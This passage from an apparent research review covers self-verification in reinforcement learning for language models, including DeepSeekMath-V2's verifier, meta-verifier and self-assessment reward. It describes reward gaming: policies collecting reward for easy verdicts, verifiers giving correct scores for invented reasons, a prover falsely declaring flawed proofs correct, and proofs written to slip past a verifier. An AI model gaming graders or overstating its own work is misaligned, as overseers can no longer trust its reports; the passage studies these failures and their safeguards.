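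Chen and colleagues believe the solutions were shorter because the policy learned to notice when its reasoning had gone wrong and stopped checking needlessly. In support, they report that when models continued solutions containing inserted mistakes, the model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve. Accuracy may have held up for a simpler reason, which is that a model without an answer key often has to solve a problem to judge an answer to it, so learning to judge is also practice in solving. The length difference may be partly because training to solve rewards long attempts when they succeed, whereas training to judge never rewards a solution.

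The paper also argues that learning to solve problems does not improve a model's judgement of solutions. It tested the models on solutions written by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training to solve changed judging accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. These results support the argument for the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters the two kinds of training helped almost equally. Feng and colleagues may therefore be right that judgement improves along with problem solving, at least in some models.

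Alternating between training to solve and training to judge gave the best average for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3%. Combining both objectives in each update gave 21.1% and 37.2%, and the largest model did worse than when it was trained only to solve. The gains from alternating are modest, and the judging phases require extra computation.

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Meituan, where some of Chen's co-authors work. The team observed that even advanced reasoning models that can produce good solutions often struggle to judge them without a known answer, so it added self-verification to reinforcement learning as an auxiliary task. When the policy stops improving, training switches to a phase in which the policy judges its own rollouts, with an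 emphasis on difficult cases.

Judging is easier than solving and usually earns more reward, so a policy could neglect its solutions and collect reward for easy verdicts. The LongCat team guards against this by tying each verdict's influence to the quality of the solution being judged. The team says the judging phases made training converge faster and improved the solutions, but its report gives no figures or comparison run. The report provides stronger support for the finding that strong solvers can be poor judges of their own work than for this remedy.

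### Proofs without an answer to match

Chen and colleagues could label verdicts automatically because each problem had a known answer. A mathematical proof has no such answer to check against, and a language model trained on final answers may still write invalid proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore began by training a language model, the verifier, to judge proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and give a score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

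A verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason, much as a solver can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a second judge that checks whether the faults identified in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the score. They trained it on expert ratings of such analyses and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier produced the quality figures, so they may overstate the improvement.

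The team next trained a prover, using the verifier's score as its reward. When it asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the prover tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The final version of the reward therefore includes the accuracy of this self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-analysis

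The proof score comes from the verifier, and the quality score comes from the same kind of check the meta-verifier makes. A response in the wrong format receives a reward of 0. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, which requires a quality score of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
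| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

An accurate admission of failure receives a higher reward than a false claim of success, but a lower one than any partly successful proof. Suppose the prover assigns probability p to its proof being complete and 1 − p to its being fatally flawed. Leaving aside the quality score, its expected reward is p if it claims success and 0.24 + 0.52p if it reports failure. Claiming success therefore has the higher expected reward only when p is above one half. Self-graded training without safeguards, by contrast, always rewarded a favourable verdict.

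The proof scores come from a separate verifier, so the prover cannot raise them by grading itself more generously. It can still learn to write proofs whose flaws the verifier misses, so training alternates between the two models. New proofs from the improved prover become training data for the verifier, and the next prover starts from the improved verifier's weights. When DeepSeek developed R1, it objected to the resources needed to retrain a PRM. It accepted retraining in this project because no simpler check was available.

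Labelling the new proofs by hand became slow, so the team automated it in the last two rounds. The verifier analysed each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, a vote among several further checks decided whether it was real. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses passed this vote, the proof got their score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1. The paper reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no rate of agreement. Repeated analyses can catch a flaw that the verifier sometimes misses, but not one that it always misses. Proofs with such flaws enter the training data labelled "correct", the same kind of shared error that breaks training on votes.

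In the competition tests, human experts judged the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results required a large search that kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and refined them for up to 16 rounds. They show that a learned verifier can support very strong proofs, but they don't isolate the benefit of rewarding self-assessment, because the paper doesn't compare provers trained with and without that reward.

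A smaller experiment tested the self-assessments more directly. The prover revised its proofs of Olympiad shortlist problems until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The proofs improved with more attempts, and those the prover rated highest were better than average. But the team's own verifier graded these proofs, and the prover had trained to match that verifier's scores, so expert grades would be more convincing.

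### What the designs borrow from PRMs

These methods combine the two approaches in different proportions.

| Design | Shared with PRMs | Shared with self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-SVeRL | Separate judgements of parts of the task, with labelled examples to train the judge | The policy judges its own responses |
| Majority-vote rewards | The verdict enters the reward | The policy's own answers supply the verdict |
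| Learning to Self-Verify | Correctness labels train a judge | The policy judges its own answers, and the skill is meant to improve its reasoning |
| LongCat's auxiliary task | Judging is a training objective | The policy judges its own rollouts |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A judge trained on expert scores rewards the policy | The policy finds and repairs faults in its own proof |

None of them scores each step, which is the defining feature of a PRM. Soft-SVeRL's checklist comes closest, but its items are requirements for the whole response, and their scores are combined into a single reward. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier may identify the exact line where a proof fails, but only the overall score is used to update the prover, so every part of a proof still receives the same credit.
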